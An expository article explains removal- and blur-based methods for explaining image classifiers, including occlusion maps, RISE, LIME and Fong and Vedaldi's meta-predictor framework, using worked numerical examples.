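# Meta-predictors and blurred-region tests for explaining image classifiers

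## What it means to test a classifier by removing part of an image

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a score for every label on a fixed list, such as "flute", "espresso" or "pickup". Modern classifiers learn their rules from labelled photographs, and nobody writes those rules down, so researchers have built tools to find out which parts of a picture a given score depends on. One family of tools hides part of the picture, runs the classifier again and compares the two scores. This comparison is a removal test, or a blurred-region test if the experimenter blurs the region instead of painting over it.

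The opening example in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2017) is a photograph that a network labels "flute" with a probability of 0.9973. Blurring one region lowers the probability to 0.0007. A search procedure found this region by looking for the smallest amount of blur that would make the probability collapse. The paper places such tests within a general account of explanation, where an explanation is a "meta-predictor", a rule that predicts how the classifier will respond and that anyone can grade by how often it is right.

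The two flute numbers support the causal claim that, for this network and this photograph, blurring this region is enough to destroy the "flute" score. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, trace the reasoning to John Stuart Mill's method of difference: if two cases differ in only one circumstance and have different outcomes, that circumstance is the cause or part of it.

The drop in score does not show that the region coincides with the flute. Nor does it show that the region is sufficient for the label, which would have to be tested by blurring everything else and leaving the region sharp. The rest of the picture may still contribute to the score while the region is visible. The search returns only one region, and blurring a different one might have lowered the score just as much. Mill's method also requires a single difference, but blurring replaces detail with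 a smooth smudge, so part of the drop may come from the smudge. How little of the picture had to be blurred is more informative than the size of the drop, because the search selects for a large drop.

### Scores and networks

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw number per class, called a logit. Writing z_k for the logit of class k, the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

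p_c = exp(z_c) / Σ_k exp(z_k)

The target score is the classifier's output for the class under explanation, either the logit z_c or the probability p_c. The two can behave differently in a removal test because softmax computes p_c from the logits of all classes, so p_c falls when another class's logit rises, even if z_c is unchanged. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) use a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball. When they cover the dog's face but not the ball, the probability of "Pomeranian" drops sharply and the most probable label becomes "tennis ball". We cannot tell from this drop alone how much is due to lost evidence for the dog and how much to a stronger response to the ball.

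Softmax also compresses differences near 0 and 1. In log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), the flute score falls roughly 13 units, from about 5.9 to about −7.3. A region whose removal lowered the probability from 0.9973 to 0.90 would seem almost irrelevant if measured in probability, but it would account for 3.7 of those units.

Most image classifiers are either convolutional networks or vision transformers. A convolutional network passes the image through a stack of layers, each of which slides small learned filters over the output of the layer below and often keeps only the strongest response in each neighbourhood. Its final layers combine these responses into logits. Fong and Vedaldi got most of their results with GoogLeNet, a convolutional network. A vision transformer cuts the image into a grid of square patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers, and at every layer updates each list with a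 weighted mixture of all the lists. It can therefore combine distant parts of the image from the first layer, while an early filter in a convolutional network covers only a few neighbouring pixels.

### Masks, replacements and blur

Neither kind of network, in its usual form, accepts an image with a hole in it. Every pixel needs some value, so "removing" a region means putting something else there. A mask records where: it assigns each pixel u a number m(u) between 0 and 1, where 1 keeps the pixel intact and 0 perturbs it fully. The replacement is whatever stands in for the removed content. For an image x, Fong and Vedaldi define a constant replacement with an average colour μ, and a noise replacement with a random value η(u) drawn afresh for each pixel:

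constant: m(u)·x(u) + (1 − m(u))·μ

noise: m(u)·x(u) + (1 − m(u))·η(u)

Fong and Vedaldi's third option is Gaussian blur, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it. A pixel at distance d gets a weight proportional to exp(−d²/2σ²), where σ is the blur width. They set the maximum width to 10 pixels. At that setting, a pixel 10 pixels away gets about 61% of the centre pixel's weight, one 20 pixels away about 14%, and one 30 pixels away about 1%. This removes details such as print, fur and sharp outlines but keeps broad areas of light and colour.

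With blur, the mask m sets the width of the blur at each pixel u as σ(u) = 10·(1 − m(u)). The formula printed in the paper has m(u) in place of 1 − m(u). This is almost certainly a slip, because it would blur the pixels the mask is supposed to keep, which contradicts the paper's other two formulas and its description of the search.

Researchers usually present the result as a heatmap, an image-sized grid with one number per pixel, drawn in colour over the photograph. *Saliency Maps*, a chapter in Christoph Molnar's textbook on interpretable machine learning, lists several other names for it, including sensitivity map and pixel attribution map. Conventions differ between papers. In the heatmaps in *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018), redder means more important. A learned blur mask instead has low values on the important pixels, so Fong and Vedaldi subtract it from 1 when they show it beside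 other methods.

### Three choices that define a removal method

Covert and colleagues found 26 published explanation methods that all remove part of the input and observe the effect on the model. Three choices define each method: how it removes content, which model output it observes, and how it summarizes the results for a person to read. Any option for one choice can go with any option for the others.

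The last choice is necessary because there are too many possible masks to score them all. Fong and Vedaldi's mask for GoogLeNet is a grid of 28 by 28 cells. If each cell could only be on or off, there would be 2^784, or about 10^236, possible masks. A method therefore has to select some of them and summarize their scores.

A sliding patch, as in Zeiler and Fergus, covers one square after another. RISE, the method of Petsiuk and colleagues, darkens random combinations of regions and averages the results. The learned blur mask produced the flute result. Covert and Lee's lecture slides, *Removal-based explanations* (2022), cover the same three methods, and the choices are as follows.

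| Method | How it removes content | Output it watches | How it summarises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding patch | Covers a square with grey | Probability of the correct class | The score drop at each position of the patch |
| Random masks | Dims pixels towards zero | Score of the target class | For each pixel, the average score over the masks that keep it |
| Learned blur mask | Blurs, with σ up to 10 pixels | Softmax probability of the target class | One small region whose blurring makes the score collapse |

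Covert and colleagues say the sliding-patch method replaces part of the image with zeros, while Zeiler and Fergus describe covering it with a grey square. The two descriptions probably agree, because Zeiler and Fergus subtract the average training image from every picture before it enters the network. A zero at that stage corresponds to a nondescript average colour.

The choice of summary can change the explanation even when the other two choices stay fixed, and the different explanations can all describe the classifier correctly. Suppose an image has two regions, A and B, either of which is enough for a score of 0.9, and an irrelevant region C. With both A and B removed, the score is 0. Removing any one region leaves the score at 0.9, so a heatmap of score drops is blank. Another method uses random masks that keep each region with probability one half, and gives each region the average score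 over the masks that keep it. A and B then get 0.9, but C gets 0.675, because A or B is usually visible when C is. A search for the smallest region whose removal destroys the score returns A and B together, provided its penalty on size is not too heavy.

The most disputed choice is how to remove content. Covert and colleagues require that once a method has removed part of an image, the result must not depend on what that part contained. Painting the region grey meets this requirement, but they conclude that blur only approximates removal because a blurred region still varies with the original. However, grey can produce images unlike any in the classifier's training data. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), a review of methods for explaining classifiers of tissue images, recommends blurring or inpainting (filling the gap with generated content) over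 solid colours, on the ground that solid colours create unrealistic tissue textures and misleading results.

Covert and colleagues favour a more demanding replacement on theoretical grounds. They propose averaging the classifier's output over everything the hidden part could have contained, weighted by how likely each possibility is given the visible part. They prove that this is the only way of removing content that stays consistent with the probabilities in the data. They acknowledge that it can make a feature look important even though the model doesn't use it. Suppose a classifier responds only to boats, and boats nearly always appear with water. If the boat is hidden and the water is left visible, the likely fillings contain boats, so the average score stays high and the water looks important. This is a serious objection for someone who wants to know what the classifier computes, and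 cruder replacements may serve better.

### Three questions that a heatmap seems to answer

People read heatmaps as showing where the object is, where a person would look to recognise it, or what the classifier's output depends on. These regions often coincide, so they are easy to confuse.

A classifier's output can depend most on a different object from the one a person would point to. GoogLeNet labels one photograph "chocolate sauce" with a probability of 0.610, and a person would point to the jar full of sauce. When Fong and Vedaldi blurred a box around the jar, the probability fell to 0.351. When they instead blurred a box around a spoon, which their learned mask had marked, it fell to 0.015. The output depends on both objects, but much more on the spoon. They suggest this is because the training pictures for this class contain more spoons than jars, which seemed to be the case when they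 looked through some of them. They did not count, but the drops in probability show that the output depends on the spoon whatever the reason.

Checking whether a heatmap falls inside a box drawn around the object shows only whether the heatmap locates the object. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a car on a road. If the classifier partly relies on the road, an accurate heatmap will mark the road, and a comparison with the car's outline will count this as an error. For the same reason, Fong and Vedaldi did not expect their masks to be especially good at finding objects, but they still tested them with the "pointing game", which counts a hit when the strongest point of a heatmap lies on an object of the right class. Their masks hit 37.5% of the time on about 20,000 images. Always choosing the centre of the picture scored 27.9%. The best method, contrastive excitation backpropagation,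 which passes a class signal backwards through the network, scored 51.0%.

The same winning method marked the rear bumper of a pickup truck in one of the paper's photographs. Blurring a box there raised the "pickup" probability from 0.717 to 0.850, while blurring a box placed by the learned mask lowered it to 0.018. One image is not enough to rank the two methods, and the learned mask had an advantage because its search had minimised this same score. Still, the bumper is part of the truck, so marking it would pass any test of location, even though blurring it did not lower the score on this image.

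### How gradient heatmaps differ

The main alternative to removal is the gradient heatmap, which shows how fast the target score would change if each pixel changed by a tiny amount. It is a local rule, valid close to the original image, and one backward pass through the network computes it for all pixels. Removal tests instead make a large change that a person can see and repeat. Sliding patches and random masks need no access to the network's internals, but they require a separate run for every altered image. The learned blur mask uses gradients to find the region to blur, over 300 steps in Fong and Vedaldi's standard setting, and produces an edited picture that anyone can feed to the classifier.

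Small and large changes to an image can give very different impressions of how sensitive a classifier is. The slope of a softmax probability with respect to its own logit is p(1 − p), which is at most 0.25 and is about 0.003 at the flute's probability of 0.9973. Small changes therefore barely affect this probability, but blurring one region of the image brings it close to zero.

Some methods make heatmaps by passing signals backwards through the classifier. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues found that some of these methods produce maps that depend neither on the model nor on the data it learned from, and they warn against judging maps by eye. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM, which weights a late layer's responses by gradients, passed their tests. Guided backpropagation, which alters the backward pass to get sharper pictures, failed. *Understanding Deep Networks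 via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (2019), a later paper by Fong, Mandela Patrick and Vedaldi, adds that some backward methods draw the same map whichever output they are meant to explain. A removal test cannot fail in quite this way, because it measures the classifier's own score for the chosen class. However, its result depends on what replaces the removed region, since a grey square and a blur can lower the score by different amounts.

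## Covering one region at a time

The sliding patch is the simplest removal test because the experimenter doesn't have to guess which regions matter. Zeiler and Fergus moved a grey square across a picture and recorded the classifier's output at each position.

1. Run the classifier on the intact image x and note the target score f(x).
2. Place a patch with sides of p pixels in the top left corner, run the classifier again and note the new score.
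3. Move the patch s pixels to the right (s is the stride) and repeat. At the end of a row, go back to the left edge and down s pixels, until the patch has crossed the whole image.
4. For each position, subtract the new score from f(x), and draw the differences as a heatmap, the occlusion map.

On a 224-pixel image, a 32-pixel patch with a stride of 8 pixels has (224 − 32)/8 + 1 = 25 positions in each direction. The classifier therefore runs on 25 × 25 = 625 covered images, plus the intact one. Halving the stride to 4 pixels raises the number of covered images to 49 × 49 = 2,401.

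When patches overlap, the usual rule is to give each pixel the average drop over all the patch positions that cover it. With the settings above, 16 positions cover a pixel near the middle and only one covers a corner pixel, so summing the drops instead would make the centre look important in almost any picture.

Zeiler and Fergus tested whether their network locates the object or relies on its surroundings. In three photographs, the probability of the correct class fell sharply when the square covered the object, so they concluded that the network does locate it. They also recorded the response of the fifth-layer filter that responded most strongly to the intact picture. In a photograph of a car, this filter responded to text on the bodywork, but the class probability depended most on a wheel. In another, the filter responded to faces, while the probability depended on a dog. A strong response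 inside the network is therefore a poor guide to what the class score depends on. Three chosen photographs are not enough to establish how often the filter and the class score depend on different parts of a picture, and the description of the test omits the square's size and stride.

They also placed patches by hand over the same eye or the nose in five photographs of dogs, to test whether hiding the same part changes the network's internal responses in the same direction each time. In the fifth layer, the measure of inconsistency was 0.067 to 0.079 for the facial parts and 0.107 for random regions. By the seventh layer, the difference had almost disappeared (about 0.069 against 0.073).

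### Patch size, stride and shape

An occlusion map depends on the patch size as well as the classifier. *SAM* (2020), a study of how sensitive explanation methods are to their settings, shows this with a tennis ball on a black background. When the ball was 84 pixels wide, patches of 5, 17 and 29 pixels gave blank maps, because enough of the ball stayed visible wherever the patch was. When the ball was 19 pixels wide, the marked area grew with the patch until it was larger than the ball, because a larger patch overlaps the ball from more positions. A 53-pixel patch, for example, overlaps a 19-pixel ball at 71 positions along each axis. Choosing the right patch size would therefore require knowing the size of the evidence beforehand.

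In the same study's tests on 1,735 photographs, changing the patch size altered the maps more than changing the learned blur mask's settings altered its masks. Even when the patch size changed by only one pixel, from 53 to 52 or 54, the error in locating the object varied with a standard deviation of about 10% for two ordinary networks.

Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, tested patches as small as a single pixel. These had a measurable effect, which they had not expected, but it was hard to make sense of which pixels raised the score and which lowered it. Very large patches blurred the map, so they settled on patches 10 pixels wide. Their method is slow because it moves the patch one pixel at a time and tries 10 fillings at each position. A 224-pixel image requires 215 × 215 × 10 = 462,250 runs, and GoogLeNet took about 30 minutes per image.

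A longer stride requires fewer runs but can miss small objects. With a 32-pixel patch and a stride of 8, at least one patch position fully covers any object up to 25 pixels wide. A stride of 32 requires only 49 runs, but an object that sits where four patches meet is only ever partly hidden.

A hard-edged square also adds four sharp lines to the picture, and the classifier may respond to them. In the *Supplementary Materials* to their 2017 paper, Fong and Vedaldi therefore blurred the image inside circles 35 pixels across, using a Gaussian of σ = 10, and softened the circles' edges with the same σ. They compared these masks with 35-pixel grey squares. The document gives a stride of 28 pixels for the circles but also lists 784 (28 × 28) masks, which fits a stride of 8.

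They expected the circles to do better because soft edges and blur should trigger fewer artifacts. The comparison cannot isolate that cause, since the shape, the edge and the replacement all change. The circles also remove less, because softening a 35-pixel disc with σ = 10 leaves even its centre at about 78% of full strength unless it is rescaled afterwards.

In another variant, which has no fixed region size, Fong and Vedaldi drew circles at random positions, with radii that matched the sizes of objects in 8,000 training examples. Among the 10% of circles that lowered the score most, they chose the smallest and used its centre as the answer. This is close to a search for the smallest decisive region, but it works by trial and error.

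### Random masks and fixed segments

RISE, the method of Petsiuk and colleagues, covers many places at once. It multiplies the image by N random masks M_1 to M_N, runs the classifier on each result, and gives pixel u the value

S(u) ≈ (1 / (N · E[M])) · Σ_i f(x ⊙ M_i) · M_i(u)

Here ⊙ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication, which darkens masked pixels, and E[M] is the average mask value, 0.5 in the paper's experiments. If every mask value were 0 or 1, S(u) would estimate the average score over the masks that keep u. As with region C in the earlier example, that average can be high for an irrelevant pixel, so S(u) is informative only when compared with the values at other pixels in the same map.

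To make a mask, RISE keeps or drops each cell of a 7 by 7 grid with equal probability, enlarges the grid smoothly to 256 by 256 pixels, and cuts out a 224-pixel window at a random offset. Petsiuk and colleagues use a coarse grid because switching pixels independently can make the score jump erratically and leaves far too many possible masks to sample well. The coarse grid lowers the resolution, because each cell is 32 pixels wide.

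RISE used 4,000 masks for the VGG16 network and 8,000 for ResNet-50. The sliding-patch baseline, with a patch 64 pixels wide and a stride of 8, needs only 441 runs. Both methods were scored by deleting pixels in the order of importance given by each map and measuring the area under the falling probability curve, where lower is better. On ResNet-50, RISE scored 0.108 and the sliding patch 0.142. RISE had 18 times as many runs, so the result doesn't show which method would do better with the same number of runs.

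Such a map can help explain a classifier's mistake. In one of their examples, ResNet-50 finds a cow in a photograph of sheep, and the map for "cow" marks the one black sheep. They suggest that the mistake occurred because black sheep were scarce in the training data.

Because the masks are random, two RISE maps of the same image differ. Petsiuk and colleagues acknowledge that some of their maps are noisy, especially when objects vary in size. *GeoXplain* (2026), which applies RISE to weather-forecasting models, compared maps made from independent draws of masks. The average correlation between maps was about 0.06 with 32 masks and 0.68 with 1,024. The comparison covered only a handful of cases on a different kind of model, but 0.68 is still low for two measurements of the same thing. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of masks, so halving it takes four times as many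 model runs. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* advises authors to report the number, size and stride of their masks.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduces LIME, which first divides the picture into superpixels, connected patches of similar pixels. LIME greys out random sets of superpixels, runs the classifier on each altered picture, and fits a weighted sum that predicts the classifier's score based on which superpixels are visible. Samples closer to the original picture count more in the fit. In the image example, the sum uses at most 10 superpixels, and their weights are the explanation. Explaining one image took around 10 minutes with Google's Inception network.

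Superpixels follow outlines better than squares do, but they are fixed before the first test, so LIME cannot mark only part of one. Hiding segments also cannot explain behaviour that has no location in the image. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro". *SAM* adds that LIME's maps often change with the random seed.

### Getting by with fewer runs

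Covering every position becomes impractical on very large images. Tissue scans in pathology can have several billion pixels, and a tumour may fill a tiny part of one. Danese, Lombardi and Di Noia (2026), in *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels*, start with a grid of 4 by 4 large squares and replace each in turn with a coarse, blocky version of itself. They split only those squares whose replacement changes the score by more than a set fraction of the largest change, then test the quarters, and so on down to a minimum size. If no more than k squares qualify at each level, a search through ℓ levels takes at most

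17 + 4kℓ runs.

For a square image 8,192 pixels wide and a minimum square 32 pixels wide, ℓ is 6. With k = 4, the search needs at most 113 runs, whereas covering each 32-pixel square once would take 65,536. The full method adds 127 runs with random masks to rank the regions that the search left alone.

On whole tissue scans, Danese and colleagues' method used a median of 176 runs. They scored the maps by the probability that a tumour patch outranks a normal one, where 0.5 is chance. Their method scored 0.949, plain occlusion 0.625 and RISE 0.608, and RISE took almost 11 hours on a single scan. An earlier method that also splits squares into quarters scored 0.922, which was not statistically significantly different from 0.949. The maps were compared with an outline of the tumour, so the score only measures how well they locate it. Danese and colleagues also acknowledge that the search can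 miss evidence. If the evidence in a large square also appears elsewhere, the square can seem unimportant, and the search then never looks inside it.

Another way to run the classifier fewer times is to choose better regions to cover. *Less is More* (2025) searches for a small, decisive subset of regions, which can be superpixels, square patches or objects found by a segmentation model. The paper notes that the way the image is divided limits how good the search can be.

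The amount of computation matters even more for vision-language models, which take a picture and a question and answer in text. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) avoids scanning the image. For the question "Is there a spoon in the image?" it extracts the word "spoon", uses a detector to find the spoon, and perturbs only that region, for instance with Gaussian blur. If the detector finds nothing, the test perturbs the whole image, which happened for about 19% of questions on one benchmark with many charts. The test takes little computation and checks whether the model uses the region it should. It could not have discovered the spoon in the chocolate sauce picture, because nobody would have asked about a spoon.

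*Attention, Please! PixelSHAP Reveals What Vision-Language Models Actually Focus On* (2025) hides whole objects, so the shape of the patch is again a problem. A mask that follows an object's outline exactly can leave a recognisable silhouette, while a rectangular box may also hide neighbouring objects. As a compromise, the paper uses a box that leaves the neighbouring objects visible.

Work on chest X-rays goes further by using anatomical regions as the units. *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (2026) compares this approach with occlusion and RISE, both using black patches of 8 by 8 pixels. Patches that small may disadvantage occlusion, given the blank maps for the large tennis ball.

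*Tracing the Evidence* (2026) removes pieces of the input to check an existing heatmap for a model that writes out its reasoning. Running the model once for each piece would take too much computation, so the method ranks the pieces by importance and removes them in at most 20 groups, blurring the image regions and blanking the words of the question.

### Reading a drop, no change and a rise

A region is naturally read as evidence for a class if covering it lowers the class score, as evidence against the class if the score rises, and as irrelevant if the score doesn't change. Zintgraf and colleagues read their maps this way, measuring the change in log-odds. In a picture that GoogLeNet labels "cockatoo", they count the bird's face as evidence for the label and parts of its body as evidence against it. They suspect that the body supports the second most likely class, "white wolf".

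That suspicion relates to the earlier problem with the Pomeranian and the tennis ball. Suppose there are only two classes, the target with a logit of 4 and a rival with a logit of 2. The target's probability is then e⁴/(e⁴ + e²) = 0.88. The table shows how four patches could affect that probability.

| Effect of the patch | Target logit | Rival logit | Target probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (intact image) | 4 | 2 | 0.88 |
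| Lifts the rival | 4 | 4 | 0.50 |
| Lowers the target | 2 | 2 | 0.50 |
| Lowers both equally | 2 | 0 | 0.88 |
| Lowers the rival | 4 | 0 | 0.98 |

The first two patches lower the target probability by the same amount, but only the second does so by hiding evidence for the target. The first leaves the target logit unchanged. The third patch hides evidence that both classes share, but the probability does not change.

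Looking only at logits would not be enough either, because the classifier's choice depends on how the logits compare. Zintgraf and colleagues show this with a photograph of an elephant for which the three most likely classes are all kinds of elephant. The logit maps for the three classes look alike, since the same features support each of them. The probability maps differ, and they highlight the ears, which decide between the three. One run yields both logits and probabilities, so there is little reason not to record both. Among published occlusion maps, Zeiler and Fergus plotted probabilities, while Fong and Vedaldi's occlusion baseline used logits.

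A rise in probability is ambiguous in the same way. When Fong and Vedaldi blurred the pickup truck's bumper and the probability of "pickup" went up, the bumper may have been evidence against "pickup" or evidence for another class. The blur may also have added something that the classifier detects as a truck.

No change is the hardest result to interpret. The region may be irrelevant, but the patch may also have been too small, two logits may have moved together, or the same evidence may have stayed visible elsewhere. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes this last problem using the Shapley value, which averages a region's contribution over all combinations of other regions that could be visible. Occlusion measures the contribution for only one combination, with all other regions visible. The paper adds that this single measurement is unbiased if the features inside the patch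 are independent of those outside. That condition seems too weak. In the earlier example with regions A and B, each drop is zero even if A and B are independent, while the Shapley value would split the credit between them.

### Evidence that something is absent

A classifier can also rely on something being absent from the image, which leaves no region to cover. *What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) defines this for single neurons, the units inside a network. A neuron encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept to the image lowers the neuron's activation.

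The simplest example is a tiny network trained to tell images with a green pixel from images without one. The output for "no green pixel" learned a positive connection to red and blue pixels and a negative one to green. A standard heatmap for this output marks the red and blue pixels, although they carry no information about the class. It can't mark the green pixel, whose absence defines the class, because that pixel isn't in the image.

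To look for the same thing in ordinary classifiers, they reversed the removal test by adding content. For each unit in a network's last layer before the classification step, they took the 100 images that activated it most and pasted a 48-pixel patch into a random corner of each. The patch came either from a random image or from the content that activated the unit least. In ResNet-50, the average activation was 0.18 without a patch, 0.16 with a random patch and 0.03 with a least-activating patch. In VGG19, the figures were 2.98, 2.68 and 0.94. Random patches had little effect, so pasting alone does not explain the fall with least-activating patches. Lost content cannot explain it either, because the patch covers less than 5% of the image. The effect was weaker in a vision transformer, where the average activation went from −0.14 without a patch to −0.18 with a random patch and −0.24 with a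 least-activating patch.

This is good evidence that many units respond to absence, but it concerns units, not class scores. To extend the claim to classes, Hesse and colleagues rely on examples. A unit that matters for "Border collie", for instance, responds to that breed's features and is suppressed by those of the Leonberger, another dog. They think absence helps most in telling similar classes apart, which is plausible but supported by only a few examples.

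When a classifier treats the absence of a feature as evidence for a class, one remedy is to explain that class on images of other classes, where the feature is present. The same idea works with a sliding patch. If covering a region of a Leonberger photograph raises the "Border collie" logit, something in that region was lowering it.

They tried the remedy on photographs of skin lesions, using training data in which every benign lesion appeared next to a colourful patch and no malignant one did. A common correction penalises the network during training if its heatmap for "benign" marks the patch. A network trained this way correctly classified only 17% of malignant lesions with a patch beside them, because it had learned to treat a missing patch as a sign of malignancy. Also penalising the "malignant" heatmap on benign images raised this to 43%. The same network correctly classified 88% of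 malignant lesions without a patch, so it still relied on the patch being absent, though less than before.

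## Explanations as rules that predict the classifier

People tend to read an occlusion map as a prediction. If covering a dog's face lowered the score once, they expect a slightly larger patch, or a patch on the next photograph of the same breed, to lower it too. The map does not specify which of these expectations it supports, so nobody can check the map against them. Fong and Vedaldi write the expectation down as a rule, called a meta-predictor, and count how often it fails.

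### The robin rule and the rotation rule

Their running example is a detector f that outputs +1 if it finds a robin in the image x and −1 if it doesn't. One rule about f is

Q₁: x shows a robin ⇔ f(x) = +1

The double arrow means that the rule fails if the detector misses a robin and also if it reports one that isn't there. The loss of the rule is the probability that it fails on a randomly drawn image:

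L₁ = E[1 − δ(Q₁)]

Here δ(Q₁) is 1 when the rule holds and 0 when it fails, and E is the average over images. The rule's accuracy, 1 − L₁, measures its faithfulness. For this rule, the loss is the detector's error rate, so a detector that is wrong on 3 images in 100 gives a loss of 0.03. Fong and Vedaldi concede that the rule is not very insightful for anyone who already knows that f is a robin detector. The rule would help someone who received the network without a description, and it is easy to understand because people know what a robin is.

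Their other example compares two outputs:

Q₂: x′ is a rotated copy of x ⇒ f(x) = f(x′)

Testing this rule requires no labels, but the loss has to be averaged over pairs of images that are rotated copies of each other. Two photographs drawn independently are practically never such copies, so the "if" part of the rule would be false and the rule would hold automatically, with a loss of 0.

### Why accuracy is not enough

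Once rules have losses, a computer can search for good ones. Fong and Vedaldi write the search as

minimise over Q: λ·R(Q) + (1/n) · Σ_i L(Q(x_i; f), x_i, f)

The candidate rules Q come from a chosen pool, and x_1 to x_n are sample images. The sum measures how often a rule fails on the samples. The penalty R(Q), weighted by λ, should favour rules that are simple and that hold beyond the n samples.

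Judging rules by accuracy alone would cause problems, as an invented example shows. Suppose we make 100 copies of a photograph and blur the same region in each, with slightly different widths and offsets. The rule "blurring this region at least halves the score" is right on 92 copies, so its loss is 0.08. Several competing rules have a lower loss.

| Rule | Loss on the 100 copies | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
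| The score stays between 0 and 1 | 0 | True of any probability |
| The score falls | 0.01 | Allows a fall of any size |
| The score falls by at least half | 0.08 | Wrong on 8 copies |
| A list of all 100 measured scores | 0 | No prediction for another copy |

The trivially true rule at the top is accurate and simple but excludes nothing. The list at the bottom is accurate and very specific, but it is complicated and doesn't extend to new copies. A duplicate of the whole classifier would extend to them with a loss of 0, but it would be as hard to understand as the original. A good explanation therefore has to be accurate, simple and informative, and the rule with a loss of 0.08 is the best of the four even though its loss is the highest.

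Fong and Vedaldi add a maximal angle θ to the rotation rule, so that it covers rotations of up to θ. The rule is trivially true at θ = 0 and becomes stronger as θ grows. Setting the penalty to R = −θ rewards more informative rules by favoring larger angles in the search.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the rule's loss is 0.01 for angles up to 10 degrees, 0.03 up to 30 degrees and 0.30 up to 90 degrees. With λ = 0.002 per degree, the totals are −0.01, −0.03 and 0.12, so the search picks 30 degrees. With λ = 0.005, the totals are −0.04, −0.12 and −0.15, so it picks 90 degrees, where the rule fails almost a third of the time. The framework makes this trade-off explicit but provides no way to choose λ.

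If a classifier's output never changed under rotations of up to 10 degrees, it would never change under any rotation, because small rotations can be repeated to make larger ones. Fong and Vedaldi suggest avoiding this problem by measuring the angle from an object's normal upright position, or by reading the rule as a claim that the output changes slowly.

### Turner's score

Ryan Turner introduced the idea of explanations as predictors in a 2015 workshop paper. A sequel, *A Model Explanation System* (2016), restates and extends his method. The motivating example is a credit card fraud detector. Human analysts review its alerts and find it difficult to proceed without knowing why an alert occurred.

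An explanation E is a yes-or-no statement about a case, for example that it includes at least two in-person transactions in the USA and then at least $1,700 spent in another country. The statement must be true of the case under review. Among the true statements in a fixed pool, the method picks the one with the highest score:

S(E) = P(E | f = 1) − P(E | f = 0)

Turner's score is how much more often a statement E is true of cases that trigger an alert than of cases that don't. A statement that is always true scores 1 − 1 = 0, and the detector's own decision rule would score 1. The score therefore gives trivially true rules no credit, whereas a plain loss rewards them. Plain loss has a similar problem with rare classes. If a robin detector outputs +1 for only 1 image in 1,000, the rule "f always outputs −1" has a loss of 0.001. Turner's score doesn't include simplicity, because the pool contains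 only statements that are simple enough.

The method estimates S(E) from random samples. To come within ε of the best score, with a probability of at most δ of failing, it needs

n = 8 · ln(4M/δ) / ε²

samples, where M is the number of functions on which the statements can set a threshold. With ε = 0.025 and δ = 0.05, the paper arrives at n = 129,099, which corresponds to M = 300. Doubling M would add only about 8,900 samples, so a large pool is affordable.

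One test concerned a classifier that recognises seven politicians from small photographs. For a picture of Colin Powell, the best statement scored 0.865. It depended on dark shading along the left side of his chin and below his left eye, and in many of the training photographs of Powell the light comes from his right. In another test, on credit applications, the method explained 99% of test cases by credit history or by the state of the applicant's checking account. But a model restricted to those two features disagreed with the original on 22.4% of the test cases, so the short statements, though useful for individual decisions, left out much of what the model does.

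The blur rule needs a comparison like Turner's. A result of 92 out of 100 copies for the marked region would be no evidence that the region is special if blurring a random region of the same size also halved the score on 90 copies. If random regions did so on only 20 copies, the marked region would clearly matter.

### Rules that hold near one image

Most heatmaps concern a single photograph x₀, so a rule behind such a map only has to hold for images close to x₀. If f is smooth, the natural choice is the first-order Taylor expansion, which extends the slope at x₀ in a straight line:

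f(x) ≈ f(x₀) + ⟨∇f(x₀), x − x₀⟩

The gradient ∇f(x₀) contains one slope per pixel. The angle brackets mean multiplying each slope by the change in its pixel and adding up the results. A gradient heatmap displays these slopes, so Fong and Vedaldi interpret it as a local meta-predictor.

A straight-line prediction from the slope at the original image can be very poor at predicting the results of removal tests. In the flute example, the slope is so shallow that the line would give a probability of about 0.96 after blurring, even if we knew in advance how far the log-odds would fall. The measured probability was 0.0007.

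Fong and Vedaldi also object that the gradient can fail to show which parts of an image matter, even when the linear approximation is exact. For a linear classifier, f(x) = ⟨w, x⟩ + b, the gradient is w for every image. With two pixels and weights w = (2, −1), for example, the gradient is (2, −1) for the image (0.9, 0.1) and also for the image (0, 0.8), in which the first pixel is black and contributes nothing to the score.

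The fault lies in the kind of change that the rule covers. The Taylor expansion allows any pixel to change in any direction, but a removal test only takes content away. Fong and Vedaldi therefore multiply the image by a mask m and differentiate with respect to the mask, starting from the intact image, where m = 1 everywhere. By the chain rule, the slope for pixel i is

∂f(x₀ ⊙ m)/∂m_i = x₀,i · ∂f/∂x_i

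This is the gradient times the input. The two images in the example now get different maps, (1.8, −0.1) and (0, −0.8). For a linear classifier, each value is also exactly how much the score would fall if that pixel were set to zero. If several pixels are set to zero together, the score falls by the sum of their values.

The result depends on the replacement, though. Multiplying by a mask fades pixels to zero, so a pixel that is already zero always gets a value of zero, even if the classifier relies on it being dark. If the replacement is a constant colour μ instead, the slope becomes (x₀,i − μ) · ∂f/∂x_i, and pixels that already have the colour μ get zero.

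With the variable-width blur described earlier, the slope at the intact image is zero everywhere, because a very narrow Gaussian puts nearly all its weight on the centre pixel and the image hardly changes as the width starts to grow from zero. The local rule would therefore predict that blurring has no effect. A useful rule about blur has to cover large perturbations, which is why learning the mask requires a search over many steps.

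### What a low loss leaves open

A rule's loss depends on the inputs chosen for testing it. Suppose the blur rule fails on 8 of 100 blurred copies but on 40 of 100 copies with grey in place of blur. Its loss is 0.08 on the blurred copies, 0.40 on the grey copies and 0.24 on an equal mixture. With ordinary photographs, a tester can at least sample from the pictures the classifier will be used on, but there is no such natural collection of partly erased images.

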